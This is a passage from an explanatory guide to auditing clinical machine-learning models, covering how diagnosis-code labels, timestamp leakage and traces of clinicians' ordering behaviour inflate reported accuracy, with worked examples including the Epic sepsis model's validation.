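Reincke and Aghaeepour blame confounders, which they showed in a simulation can make a single-disease model less specific. In real records, a confounder might be a symptom that the two cancers share, or the appointments and scans that follow it. They also trained a model to predict several cancers separately. It distinguished the cancers better and predicted them just as well.

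### Diagnosis codes at two children's hospitals

Diagnosis codes are a common source of labels, but hospitals differ greatly in how they assign them. Researchers compared 59,298 admissions at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 at Stanford's children's hospital in California. For seven conditions that a laboratory result can define, such as anaemia and low blood sugar, they checked each admission for an abnormal result and for a matching code.

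The children were similar in age, sex and death rate, but Stanford assigned codes for all seven conditions more often. The odds of a code there were 2.2 times as high for neutropenia, a shortage of one type of white blood cell, and 18.4 times as high for excess potassium. The laboratory results differed much less, so they could not explain the gap.

The codes also missed about 80% of the admissions with an abnormal result, averaged over the two hospitals and a group of adult patients at Stanford. They were rarely present when the result was normal (98% specificity). A model trained on such codes learns partly which children have a condition and partly which cases staff tend to record.

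The difference extended to individual wards. At Stanford, wards where more children had abnormal results also tended to assign more codes. In Toronto this relationship was much weaker, and for low blood sugar it was almost absent. A model trained in Toronto could learn to associate a disease with a ward where staff record it diligently.

Laboratory results are a better label, but hospital practice affects them too. Toronto ran fewer tests per day in hospital, which gave staff fewer chances to find something abnormal. The hospitals also used different normal ranges, so the same platelet count could be normal in one and abnormal in the other. Researchers can avoid this second problem by applying one fixed threshold everywhere, but that doesn't correct for the difference in testing, because a result exists only if someone ordered the test.

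### How to check a label

An overseer can check a label in three steps.

1. **Write down who created the label, when, and on what grounds.** "Heart attack" is not specific enough. Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, asks which variable the model is really predicting, for instance a raised troponin level or a particular change on an ECG. The grounds may include a clinician's opinion, as with sepsis definitions that require a doctor to have suspected infection, or the cause of death on a death certificate.
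2. **Compare the label with a measurement that does not depend on the same decisions.** Blood pressure did this for health costs, and death records did it for heart tests.
3. **Score the model and the experts again, on the same cases, with the second measurement as the label.** If the model's lead disappears, it had learned something about the first label that does not carry over to the target.

The timing in the first step matters more than it may seem. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) set up the same sepsis data as a prediction problem in four ways. The version that made each prediction a fixed time before sepsis began scored best, with an AUROC of 0.906. The best scores for the other versions were between 0.75 and 0.78. But nobody on a ward knows when sepsis will begin, so they couldn't run the model at the right moment.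 Lauritsen and colleagues concluded that the top-scoring version had little or no clinical value.

For the second step, Obermeyer suggests asking how one would get the data with an unlimited budget. The ideal measurement may be too expensive for every patient but affordable for a few hundred. If the concern is the untested patients, testing a random sample of them would be especially informative, provided the test is safe enough to give to people who may not need it.

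The comparison should also be made within groups, such as patients of the same race or in the same hospital or ward. Costs and health are closely related across all patients, so an overall correlation would have made costs look like a good label.

Two of the three models trained by Obermeyer and colleagues show how the third step can reverse a result. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model account for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-condition model. But they account for only 10.5% of chronic conditions, compared with 14.8%. A lead that holds on both labels is better evidence that a model has learned the target, but only if the second label doesn't have the same flaw as the first. Costs and diagnosis codes both depend on a patient seeing a doctor, so agreement between them would prove little about people who rarely do.

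Sometimes no second label exists. No measurement in the pneumonia records, for example, could show how asthmatic patients would have fared at home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data. An overseer can then look for natural variation in care, such as differences between emergency shifts. If care did not vary, the model's predictions apply only to patients who will receive the same care as before.

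### When the recorded process is a legitimate target

A label that reflects decisions and treatment can suit a model's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict costs reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and with that care, patients with asthma do have a lower risk.

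In such cases the label is the target, as long as everyone describes it accurately. The pneumonia model predicts death under usual care, and the cost model predicts next year's spending. If a hospital buys a spending forecast and uses it to rank patients by need, the label again differs from the target, even if the seller described the forecast accurately.

The insurer's forecast also depends on usual care continuing. If hospitals began sending asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, more of them would die and the forecast would be wrong.

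## Check when each input was recorded

A model used on the second day of a hospital stay to predict whether the patient will die can use only what the record contains that day. But researchers usually train it on a copy of the record from months or years later, which includes everything staff added or corrected in the meantime.

The overseer can check for this problem before anyone runs a model, using a list of the inputs, the dataset's documentation and help from someone who knows how the hospital's staff enter data.

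### Diagnosis codes and hospital deaths

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) tested how well the diagnosis codes from a hospital stay could alone predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Hospitals finalise these codes for billing after discharge. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 stays by 180,640 patients. Of these stays, 2% ended in death.

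The researchers trained three common types of model on the codes from each stay, without using vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The AUROCs on held-out patients were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976. Published models trained on the same data had done worse, even though they also used much of the rest of the record.

In the simplest model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. Brain death is the outcome itself, and a cardiac arrest may come only minutes before death. A palliative care code often means that staff already expected the patient to die. None of these codes would help a doctor who wants a warning on the day of admission.

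Another model's 17th most important input was the code "Superficial injury of cornea", a scratched eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such a minor injury when the patient has nothing more serious to document, so the code indicates a low risk of death. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the importance score shows how much an input helped the model, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

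The experiment also doesn't show how much of the AUROC came from hindsight. Some codes describe conditions that staff knew about when the patient arrived, such as a broken leg or long-standing diabetes. The researchers did not train a comparison model on those codes alone, and MIMIC-IV does not include when each code was added.

Ramadan and colleagues then checked how common the practice was in 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that would happen during the same stay, and 37 of the 92 used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. They did not reanalyse the 37 models, some of which may depend very little on the codes. They suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital datasets, but acknowledge that they have no evidence.

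American hospitals also flag which conditions were present on admission, but keeping only the flagged codes doesn't limit a model to what staff knew at that point. Coders add the flag after they have assigned the code, and it can mark a condition that the patient had on arrival but staff discovered days later. Codes from earlier stays are safer, as long as nobody edited them afterwards in a dispute with an insurer.

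### Four questions about each input

For each input, the overseer should ask when the event happened, when a result existed, when it became visible in the record, and whether anyone changed it later. These times can be days apart. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists five time points for a single laboratory test: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the validated result. Datasets typically include only the times of the actual collection and the validated result.

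When a laboratory finds bacteria in a patient's blood, the result often arrives more than a day after a nurse took the sample. If researchers record the result under the collection time, the model's inputs include it a day before the doctors could have seen it.

Manual entries have similar problems. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and gives its time as 8:20. In another example, a nurse completes a task at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software records the planned time, 8:00. It is therefore a warning sign if most times in a column are exact hours.

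The table applies the four questions to an invented patient. The model runs at 11:00 on Tuesday and is supposed to warn of sepsis.

| Input | Event | Result existed | Visible in the record | Changed later | What the model may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound observation | 8:20 | 8:20 | 10:13 | No | The observation |
| Pulse, stamped 8:00 | 9:12 | 9:12 | 11:31 | No | Nothing |
| Potassium level | 9:30 | 10:40 | 10:40 | Corrected at 12:15 | The uncorrected value |
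| Blood culture | Monday, 16:00 | Tuesday, 18:00 | Tuesday, 18:00 | No | Only the fact that someone ordered it |
| Sepsis code for this stay | Tuesday, 15:00 | After discharge | After discharge | During billing review | Nothing |
| Diabetes code from last year's stay | Years ago | Last year | Last year | No | The code |

The potassium level is the hardest to handle. Most hospital systems don't keep a full history of changes, and researchers rarely receive it even where it exists. If the dataset stores the corrected value with the original time, the model receives a correction that nobody had made yet. If it stores the time of the correction, there seems to have been no result at 11:00, although the doctors could see one.

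### Rebuild the record

Once the overseer has these answers, the developers can reconstruct what the record contained at the moment of prediction.

1. **Fix the moment of prediction and how far ahead the model should look.** According to *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a consistent mark of a good study is that its authors state these choices, defend them and keep to them.
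2. **Select patients using only what staff knew by then.** A study that uses discharge codes to find heart patients will include people whose heart disease nobody knew about when the model was supposed to run. Excluding everyone who later died also uses knowledge of the future.
3. **Keep an entry only if the system had already stored it, with the value it had then.** Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on the storage time rather than on any other timestamp. Software can make this comparison automatically, and can do the same with the logs of AI agents.
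4. **Give an entry without a time the latest time it could have.** For a drug order that has a date but no hour, this is the end of the day. Albu and colleagues suggest placing diagnosis codes at the end of the stay, but even that is too early for a model that runs at discharge if coders finish their work a week later.
5. **Replay some finished stays.** The developers process a whole stay at once, then process it again in steps, for example six hours at a time, as the data would have arrived. The inputs for each moment should be the same both times. If they differ, later information has entered an earlier calculation.

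The replay catches programming errors but not false timestamps, because both runs rely on the same times. Albu and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of stays for events in an impossible order, such as intensive-care measurements from before the patient reached intensive care. An input that predicts suspiciously well can be another clue. If a "history of bloodstream infection" is the best predictor of a bloodstream infection, the history may include the current infection.

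Researchers should date the label, unlike the inputs, from when the sample was collected. A blood sample taken on Monday that tests positive on Tuesday shows that the patient was already infected on Monday. If they date the infection from Tuesday's result, a model that detects it on Monday night seems to have predicted it.

The records of ill and well patients must also end at comparable points. Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake in which researchers cut the records of sepsis patients at the onset of sepsis but use the whole stay for everyone else. Patients usually come off a ventilator shortly before they go home, so a model trained on these data can learn that coming off a ventilator means no sepsis. It can also use the length of the record to tell the two groups apart.

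Removing everything recorded after the outcome is necessary, and it can greatly change a model's measured performance. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reports a control experiment that deliberately kept the later data, and the AUROC rose above 0.98. But cutting off the data at the outcome is no substitute for fixing the moment of prediction, as the sepsis models of Lauritsen and colleagues showed.

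### Why "nothing from the future" is too simple

Developers often try to avoid leakage with a "no time machine" rule, which forbids any information from after the moment of prediction. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue that this rule lacks nuance and propose that developers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. An overseer can treat these as questions about when the model runs, whether its predictions are retrospective or prospective, and who they are for.

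A laboratory result recorded with a time two hours too early can spoil a model that updates its prediction every hour, but it hardly matters for a model that runs once, at discharge, to predict whether the patient will return.

A hospital counting last year's infections can use codes recorded after discharge, because nobody needs the count sooner. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found many models that use laboratory values to predict whether a patient has kidney disease, even though those values help define the disease. Such a model can help sort records, but a high score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

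A model that predicts death mainly by recognising patients already in palliative care is of little use to their doctors. Albu and colleagues suggest labelling contact with palliative care, as well as death, as an outcome. The model then has to identify patients before staff decide to involve palliative care.

The rule also misses leaks from past records. Earlier suicide attempts are among the strongest known predictors of another attempt, so it makes sense to give a model the codes for them. But a patient may go from the emergency department to a ward and then to a clinic, and receive a new code for the same attempt in each place. If one of these codes is an input and the next is the label, the model seems to predict a new attempt but is only detecting one that has already happened.

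Bentley (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, measured how often this could occur. Reviewers read the notes of 300 patients from a large Boston hospital group and examined 1,015 pairs of consecutive codes. In 835 pairs (82%), both codes referred to the same attempt. The median gap between the two codes was one day.

| First code | Second code | Pairs | Second code was a new attempt |
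|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Emergency department | 274 | 134 (49%) |
| Elsewhere | Emergency department | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Emergency department | Elsewhere | 176 | 10 (6%) |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 542 | 14 (3%) |

The method of the attempt was surprisingly little help. Even when the two codes named different methods, only 21% of the pairs were separate attempts. Time and place were more useful, because a second code recorded in an emergency department at least five days after the first referred to a new attempt 90% of the time. Bentley proposes using this criterion to identify new attempts when building models.

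The 82% figure is probably higher than the share among all patients with repeated codes, because the study selected people with two codes within 90 days of each other. The five-day rule comes from one hospital group, so another group would need to check it against its own notes. Some developers avoid the problem by predicting only first attempts, but that leaves out the patients who may be at the greatest risk.

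### When the data have no timestamps

Some datasets don't record the order of events. A large annual American telephone survey asks people about their health, including whether a doctor has ever told them they had a heart attack. Models trained to identify those who say yes typically have a reported AUROC of about 0.89. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this performance depended on inputs that might be consequences of the heart attack.

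They used the answers of 442,067 people from the 2022 survey, 5.7% of whom reported a heart attack. They sorted the inputs into five sets by risk of leakage, then trained ten types of model on each set.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | AUROC, lowest to highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.891–0.893 |
| Without chest CT scans and diagnoses of angina or coronary heart disease | 37 | 0.840–0.844 |
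| Also without previous strokes | 36 | 0.831–0.836 |
| The 37 inputs, limited to questions asked again in 2023 | 34 | 0.839–0.842 |
| Only answers that do not depend on a clinician | 15 | 0.818–0.823 |

Removing two inputs, the scan and the heart diagnosis, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, while the best and worst models never differed by more than about 0.005. A measure that gives more weight to how many of the flagged people are real cases fell further, from about 0.42 to 0.26.

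The paper's title attributes the lost accuracy to leakage, but the experiment can't quite establish that. Angina often comes before a heart attack, and a screening programme could reasonably ask about it. Removing the diagnosis therefore removes a real warning sign as well as any hindsight from diagnoses made after the heart attack. The drop of 0.05 combines both effects, and the survey has no dates that would separate them.

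Even the lower scores are not free of hindsight, because surviving a heart attack may change how people rate their health. All five sets measure how well a model recognises survivors, not whether it could predict a heart attack. When dates are missing, an overseer can still check whether a model keeps its lead over experts after the developers remove every input with doubtful timing. If it does, those inputs cannot explain the lead.

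### Entries that are on time

An input can pass every timing check and still reflect what a clinician suspects. In the invented hospital, even a perfect reconstruction of the record would keep every test order placed before the model runs, so this audit would not expose the one-input model. Lasko and colleagues cite starting antibiotics for sepsis as a real example of a leak that can occur before the label is known.

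The blood culture in the earlier table has the same problem. Its result is still hours away at 11:00, but the order already shows that someone suspects an infection. Correct timestamps cannot show how much of the model's score comes from such entries, so the overseer has to measure how well these entries alone predict the target.

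## Measure how well the recording process predicts by itself

A process-only baseline is a model that predicts the same label for the same patients but uses only information about how the data were collected, such as which tests doctors ordered and at what hour. The one-input model from the invented hospital, which had an AUROC of 0.85, is an example.

The baseline is most useful when compared with the experts' score. In the study by van Doorn and colleagues, the internists scored 0.74 and the sepsis model scored 0.85. Suppose the researchers had also trained a baseline on only the time of the laboratory request and flags for which results were present. If it had scored above 0.74, the sepsis model could have beaten the internists using that information alone. If it had scored 0.55, that information would be unlikely to explain the sepsis model's advantage.

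### Building the baseline

1. Keep the patients, the label and the moment of prediction the same as for the full model.
2. List every trace of data collection that the record holds at that moment.
3. Train one model on the traces, one on the measurements and one on both. Include age and sex in all three, and train a fourth model on age and sex alone, so that the traces don't get credit for what age predicts.
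4. Put as much effort into tuning the rival as the developers put into the full model. A weak rival makes the full model seem to add more than it does.
5. Score all the models on the same held-out patients, then repeat with a shorter and a longer list of traces.

The second step takes the most judgement.

| Input | Is it a trace? |
|---|---|
| Order for a non-routine test | Yes |
| Hour and day of a test, and time since the last one | Yes |
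| Number of results or notes in the record | Yes |
| A code that means "not measured" | Yes |
| Drugs, ventilation or an intensive-care bed | Partly, since they reflect both a decision and the patient's condition |
| Order for a test that every patient gets | No |
| Result of a test | No, but whether a result exists is a trace |

Records rarely mark which orders were routine, but as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note, an overseer can infer this from how common each order is.

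The amount of data is a trace because sicker patients leave longer records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Those whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients, and almost seven times as many days with drug orders. CONCERN, an early-warning system evaluated in a randomised trial at several sites, predicts deterioration from another trace, the patterns in how nurses document their checks on patients.

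Codes for missing results are easy to overlook. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, point out that if a database stores an unmeasured lactate as –1, the lactate column fully records whether the test was ordered. A model trained on that column is therefore not measurements-only. Replacing –1 with the average lactate doesn't solve this, because the same number then appears for every untested patient. The overseer can instead limit the comparison to patients who had the test, or to tests that everyone gets.

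Leaving out the orders may not be enough either because, as Yang and colleagues note, suspicion can also prompt staff to measure the patient. A worried nurse may take a pulse every half hour, so the list should include the number of pulse readings but not the pulse itself.

With images, researchers can do something similar by hiding the region that should matter and training a model on the rest.

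### Timing against results for 272 laboratory tests

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared traces with measurements separately for each of 272 types of laboratory test, using the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. The outcome was whether the patient was still alive three years later.

They first looked only at whether each test had been ordered for a patient, ignoring the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having an order was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol. A process-only model can therefore learn from signs that a patient is healthy as well as from signs that a doctor is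 worried.

The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted, where timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same type. They could do this for 210 tests. For 174 of them, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than the result for 118 of the 174 (68%), including white blood cell counts and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The result predicted better for the other 56, including lactate and troponin.

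The earlier example of white blood cell counts came from this study, which shows how large the effect can be. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. The time since the previous count mattered even more. Only 78.9% of patients survived if they had a normal count less than a day after another count, compared with 97.4% of those with a low count at least a year after their last.

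Much of the advantage of timing came from this interval. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which removed the interval, the result or its "high" or "low" flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day was the best for 118. The correction to *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018) changes only the scale of one graph and does not affect these figures.

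Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, and a model that combines hundreds of results with diagnoses and drugs might gain much less from timing. The hour of a test can also reflect biology, because levels of some substances in the body rise and fall over the day. The study shows that traces of the recording process can be strong predictors, but not how much any particular clinical model relies on them.

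### Predictions from hospital bills

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well such traces predict when combined. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 American hospitals. The bills list what staff did, for instance a chest X-ray, two blood cultures and an aspirin tablet, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. Their model received the charges from the first calendar day, the patient's age, sex, race, marital status and insurance, and details of the admission such as the admitting doctor's specialty.

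The researchers compared it with other researchers' published models trained on full health records, including notes and laboratory results. The table adds two ways to interpret the gap.

| Outcome | AUROC, billing model | AUROC, full-record benchmark | Billing model's share of the benchmark's gain over guessing | Pairs ranked wrongly, billing model | Pairs ranked wrongly, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
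| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% | 11% | 5% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% | 29% | 23% |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% | 18% | 14% |

Guessing scores 0.5, so for death the billing model gains 0.39 and the benchmark 0.45. The billing model therefore achieves 87% of the benchmark's gain without using any measurements, but it ranks more than twice as many pairs wrongly. Comparing errors is a better guide to what the full record might add. The benchmark removes 55% of the billing model's ranking errors for death, but only about a fifth of them for readmission and long stays.

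Neither calculation isolates the value of the measurements, because the two sets of scores come from different hospitals and patients. The benchmark used 216,221 patients at two hospitals, and its developers tuned it to each hospital with more than 200,000 hours of processor time. It also had 24 hours of data, whereas the billing model had half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. But the billing model had nearly 200 times as many admissions as the benchmark had patients.

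The billing model's score reflects facts about the patients as well as doctors' suspicions. Age predicts death regardless of what doctors suspect, and a charge for a ventilator shows that the patient could not breathe unaided.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also trained a version only on patients with heart attacks. It predicted the outcomes of heart attack admissions better than the general model, even though these made up only about 1% of all admissions. They suggest that the same action means different things in different contexts. A troponin test may be a sign of danger in the general population, but it reveals little about a patient already known to have had a heart attack. This would fit a model that depends on doctors' diagnoses, but a specialised model can beat a general one for other reasons, and the experiment did not include a comparison with models trained on measurements. The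 researchers also selected these patients by a billing category that hospitals assign after discharge, so a hospital could not use it to choose between the models on the first day.

They conclude that a model must exceed these benchmarks before it can guide decisions about individual patients. But a fixed threshold is a poor test, because a model that scores 0.80 could still find patients no doctor has worried about, and another could score 0.93 by using suspicions that appear in the doctors' notes but not in the bills.

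### Comparisons on the same patients

More recent studies avoid the main weakness of the billing comparison by testing both kinds of input on the same patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer neural network on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 cancer patients in Munich to predict which of 162 complications would appear in a patient's record within two years. Its average AUROC was 0.734. A model that used only the number of measurements and the time they spanned scored 0.649, so its improvement over guessing was 64% as large as the full model's.

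The researchers designed the transformer to make doctors' suspicions harder to detect. They used 39 routine tests, averaged repeats from the same day and filled in missing results with estimates, so the inputs did not show which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. When they shuffled which test's values went into which input, the average AUROC fell to 0.57. The shuffle left the number and spacing of test days unchanged, so the model's original performance did not come from those alone. But 0.57 is below what the simple counts achieve, which suggests that the scrambled values made the predictions worse, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much the model normally gains from traces of doctors' suspicions.

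Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, adding information in stages. The training data came from 7,762 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital.

| Inputs | AUROC, later patients at the same hospital | AUROC, patients at 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
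| Mainly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Also how the measurements changed over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Also when and how often staff took them | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The traces helped slightly at the original hospital and not at all elsewhere. But when Pike trained models on the larger group of hospitals instead, the traces improved predictions both at held-out hospitals and in Boston, so traces don't always lose their value in new places.

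Pike also added the traces last, so the gain of 0.006 at the original hospital reflects only what they added to the measurements, not how well they predict on their own. If the traces had come first, their gain would have included any predictive information they share with the measurements. An overseer should therefore ask for results in both orders.

Foundation models for health records are large models trained on the sequences of events in many patients' histories and then used for several tasks. For these models, the closest recent equivalent of the billing experiment seems to be *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series* (Al Attrach, 2025), which trained transformers on records from the same Boston hospital. Removing the measured values and keeping only the codes for what happened worsened predictions of death but not of readmission. The codes can also describe a patient's condition,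 so this experiment doesn't measure the recording process alone.

The difference between death and readmission does match the older studies. The full-record benchmark improved on the billing model far more for death than for readmission. When Agniel and colleagues repeated their analysis for readmission, the timing of a test predicted the outcome better than its result did for 56 of 70 tests (80%), a higher share than for survival. This may be because readmission is partly a doctor's decision.

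### When the scores are equal

A model that scores no better than the process-only baseline may be using the same signal as the baseline or a different one that predicts equally well. In the invented hospital, the blood protein is exactly as common as the test order among both the ill and the well. If staff measure the protein in everyone, a model that uses only the protein has the same AUROC as the model that uses only the order.

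The protein might be present in exactly the patients who have a test order. Or it might be unrelated to test orders within each group, the ill and the well, which would give the following numbers.

| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Test order and protein | 64 | 9 |
| Test order only | 16 | 81 |
| Protein only | 16 | 81 |
| Neither | 4 | 729 |

Three comparisons on the same patients can separate these possibilities.

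1. Added value. A model with both inputs scores 0.94 if the protein and the orders are unrelated in this way. If they coincide, it still scores 0.85.
2. Agreement case by case. In the table, the two models agree on 806 of the 1,000 patients even though their signals have nothing in common except the disease. Most patients are well and neither model flags them, so the overseer should check the ill and the well separately. The models agree on only 68 of the 100 ill patients, which is what chance would produce for two models that each detect 80%.
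3. Performance where the models disagree. Of the 97 patients with the protein but no test order, 16 are ill (16%). Of the 733 with neither, four are (0.5%). The protein model therefore finds 16 of the 20 ill patients whom no doctor had tested.

Lübberstedt and colleagues made the first comparison against a tool that specialists use, the standard staging system for myeloma, a blood cancer. Their model alone predicted death about as well as the stage did (AUROC 0.62 against 0.64). Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.65, but this gain was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013), so the model and the stage contained partly different information.

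Disagreements can also be useful in everyday care. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a patient who has had a scan for blood clots in the lungs. A model based on the scan rates the patient as high-risk, while a model based on the doctor's subsequent actions rates the patient as low-risk. Either the first model is wrong about the scan or the doctor has missed something, so someone should look again.

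### What the comparison leaves open

A model that predicts better than the baseline hasn't necessarily learned the target, because the improvement may come from traces of the recording process that the baseline left out, such as the wording of a nurse's note. A model that adds nothing to the baseline may still have learned the target. If the protein is present in exactly the patients with a test order, it adds nothing, but it may be a real sign of disease that would still predict well in a hospital where doctors order tests differently. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that removing a set of inputs once and measuring the drop in performance cannot establish how much clinical judgment contributed.

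For tests that only some patients have, there is also a mathematical limit. Let *Y* be the outcome, *S* whether a doctor ordered the test, and *L* the level of the substance in the patient's blood, whether or not anyone measured it. The information that *L* and *S* together carry about *Y* has two parts:

$$I(Y;\,L,S)=I(Y;\,S)+I(Y;\,L\mid S)$$

The first part is what can be predicted from the test order alone, and the second is what the level adds. Untested patients also had a level, but it is not in the record. Shahin and colleagues prove that the data do not determine the second part if doctors' decisions to order the test can depend on the level.

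In the invented hospital, identifying who is ill takes an average of 0.47 bits of information per patient, and knowing whether a test was ordered provides 0.16 of those bits. The unmeasured levels of the 830 untested patients could add between 0 and almost 0.14 bits more. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow that range, but testing everyone would, because no levels would be missing.

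## Test the model before clinicians have acted

Before any doctor has ordered a test, the one-input model from the invented hospital does no better than guessing, but a model that detects the disease can still do well if there are already signs of it. An overseer can tell the two models apart by scoring only the predictions made before clinicians act.

To run this test, the overseer needs to know when clinicians recognised the problem. Nobody can observe the moment a doctor first became worried, so researchers use a recognition proxy, which is a recorded event such as the first antibiotic order. They discard every prediction made after that event and recalculate the model's score from the rest.

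Developers more often report how long before the illness their model raises an alert, even though a doctor may already be concerned by then. If a doctor orders a lactate test at 09:00, the model raises an alert at 10:00 and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00, the alert is three hours ahead of the illness but an hour behind the doctor. Yang and colleagues write this as

$$t_E-t_{AI}=(t_r-t_{AI})+(t_E-t_r)$$

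where *t<sub>E</sub>* is the recorded time of the illness, *t<sub>AI</sub>* the time of the alert and *t<sub>r</sub>* the time of the proxy. In the example, 3 = –1 + 4. The four hours owe nothing to the model, and a hospital that records illnesses later would make them longer.

In sepsis this gap can be large. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read case descriptions drawn from eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than when working on a busy ward. Even so, a model that predicts sepsis a few hours before the patient meets the definition may be no earlier than a doctor would be.

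### Choosing the proxy

Yang and colleagues compare four kinds of proxy.

| Proxy | Examples | Main weakness | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion in notes | "Suspected bile leak" | Staff may write it down late or not at all, and software extracts it imperfectly | Can be early |
| Test order | Blood culture, lactate, scan | A routine protocol may require it | Often before treatment |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | Staff have already made a decision | Usually late |
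| Codes and registries | Discharge diagnosis, complication grade | Staff may assign them after the illness is over | Can be days late |

If the proxy comes after clinicians' real suspicion, some of the remaining predictions may draw on that suspicion and make the model look better than it is. A proxy that comes too early unfairly discards predictions made before anyone was worried. This can happen when the proxy is a lactate test that a protocol requires for everyone with a fever.

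The researchers should therefore choose the proxy before they see any results, and then repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives. They also need rules for routine orders, missing times and patients who have no proxy. A patient may have no proxy even though a doctor recognised the sepsis, for example if the patient was dying and the doctor decided not to treat it.

### The first Epic sepsis model

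Epic Systems sells health-record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

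Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The objection is fair regarding the number of alerts, but the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and the model would have missed even more patients with a higher one.

The way Epic labelled sepsis probably explains some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained on those labels learns to predict when doctors will respond, so it can score well without alerting them to cases they haven't already noticed.

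In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested how well the model predicted sepsis before staff had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as the sign that staff had acted, and gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before then.

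| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff acted, the model did no better than chance, since flagging patients at random would also give about the 5% in the last row. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so the usual cut-off still included many predictions made after staff had responded.

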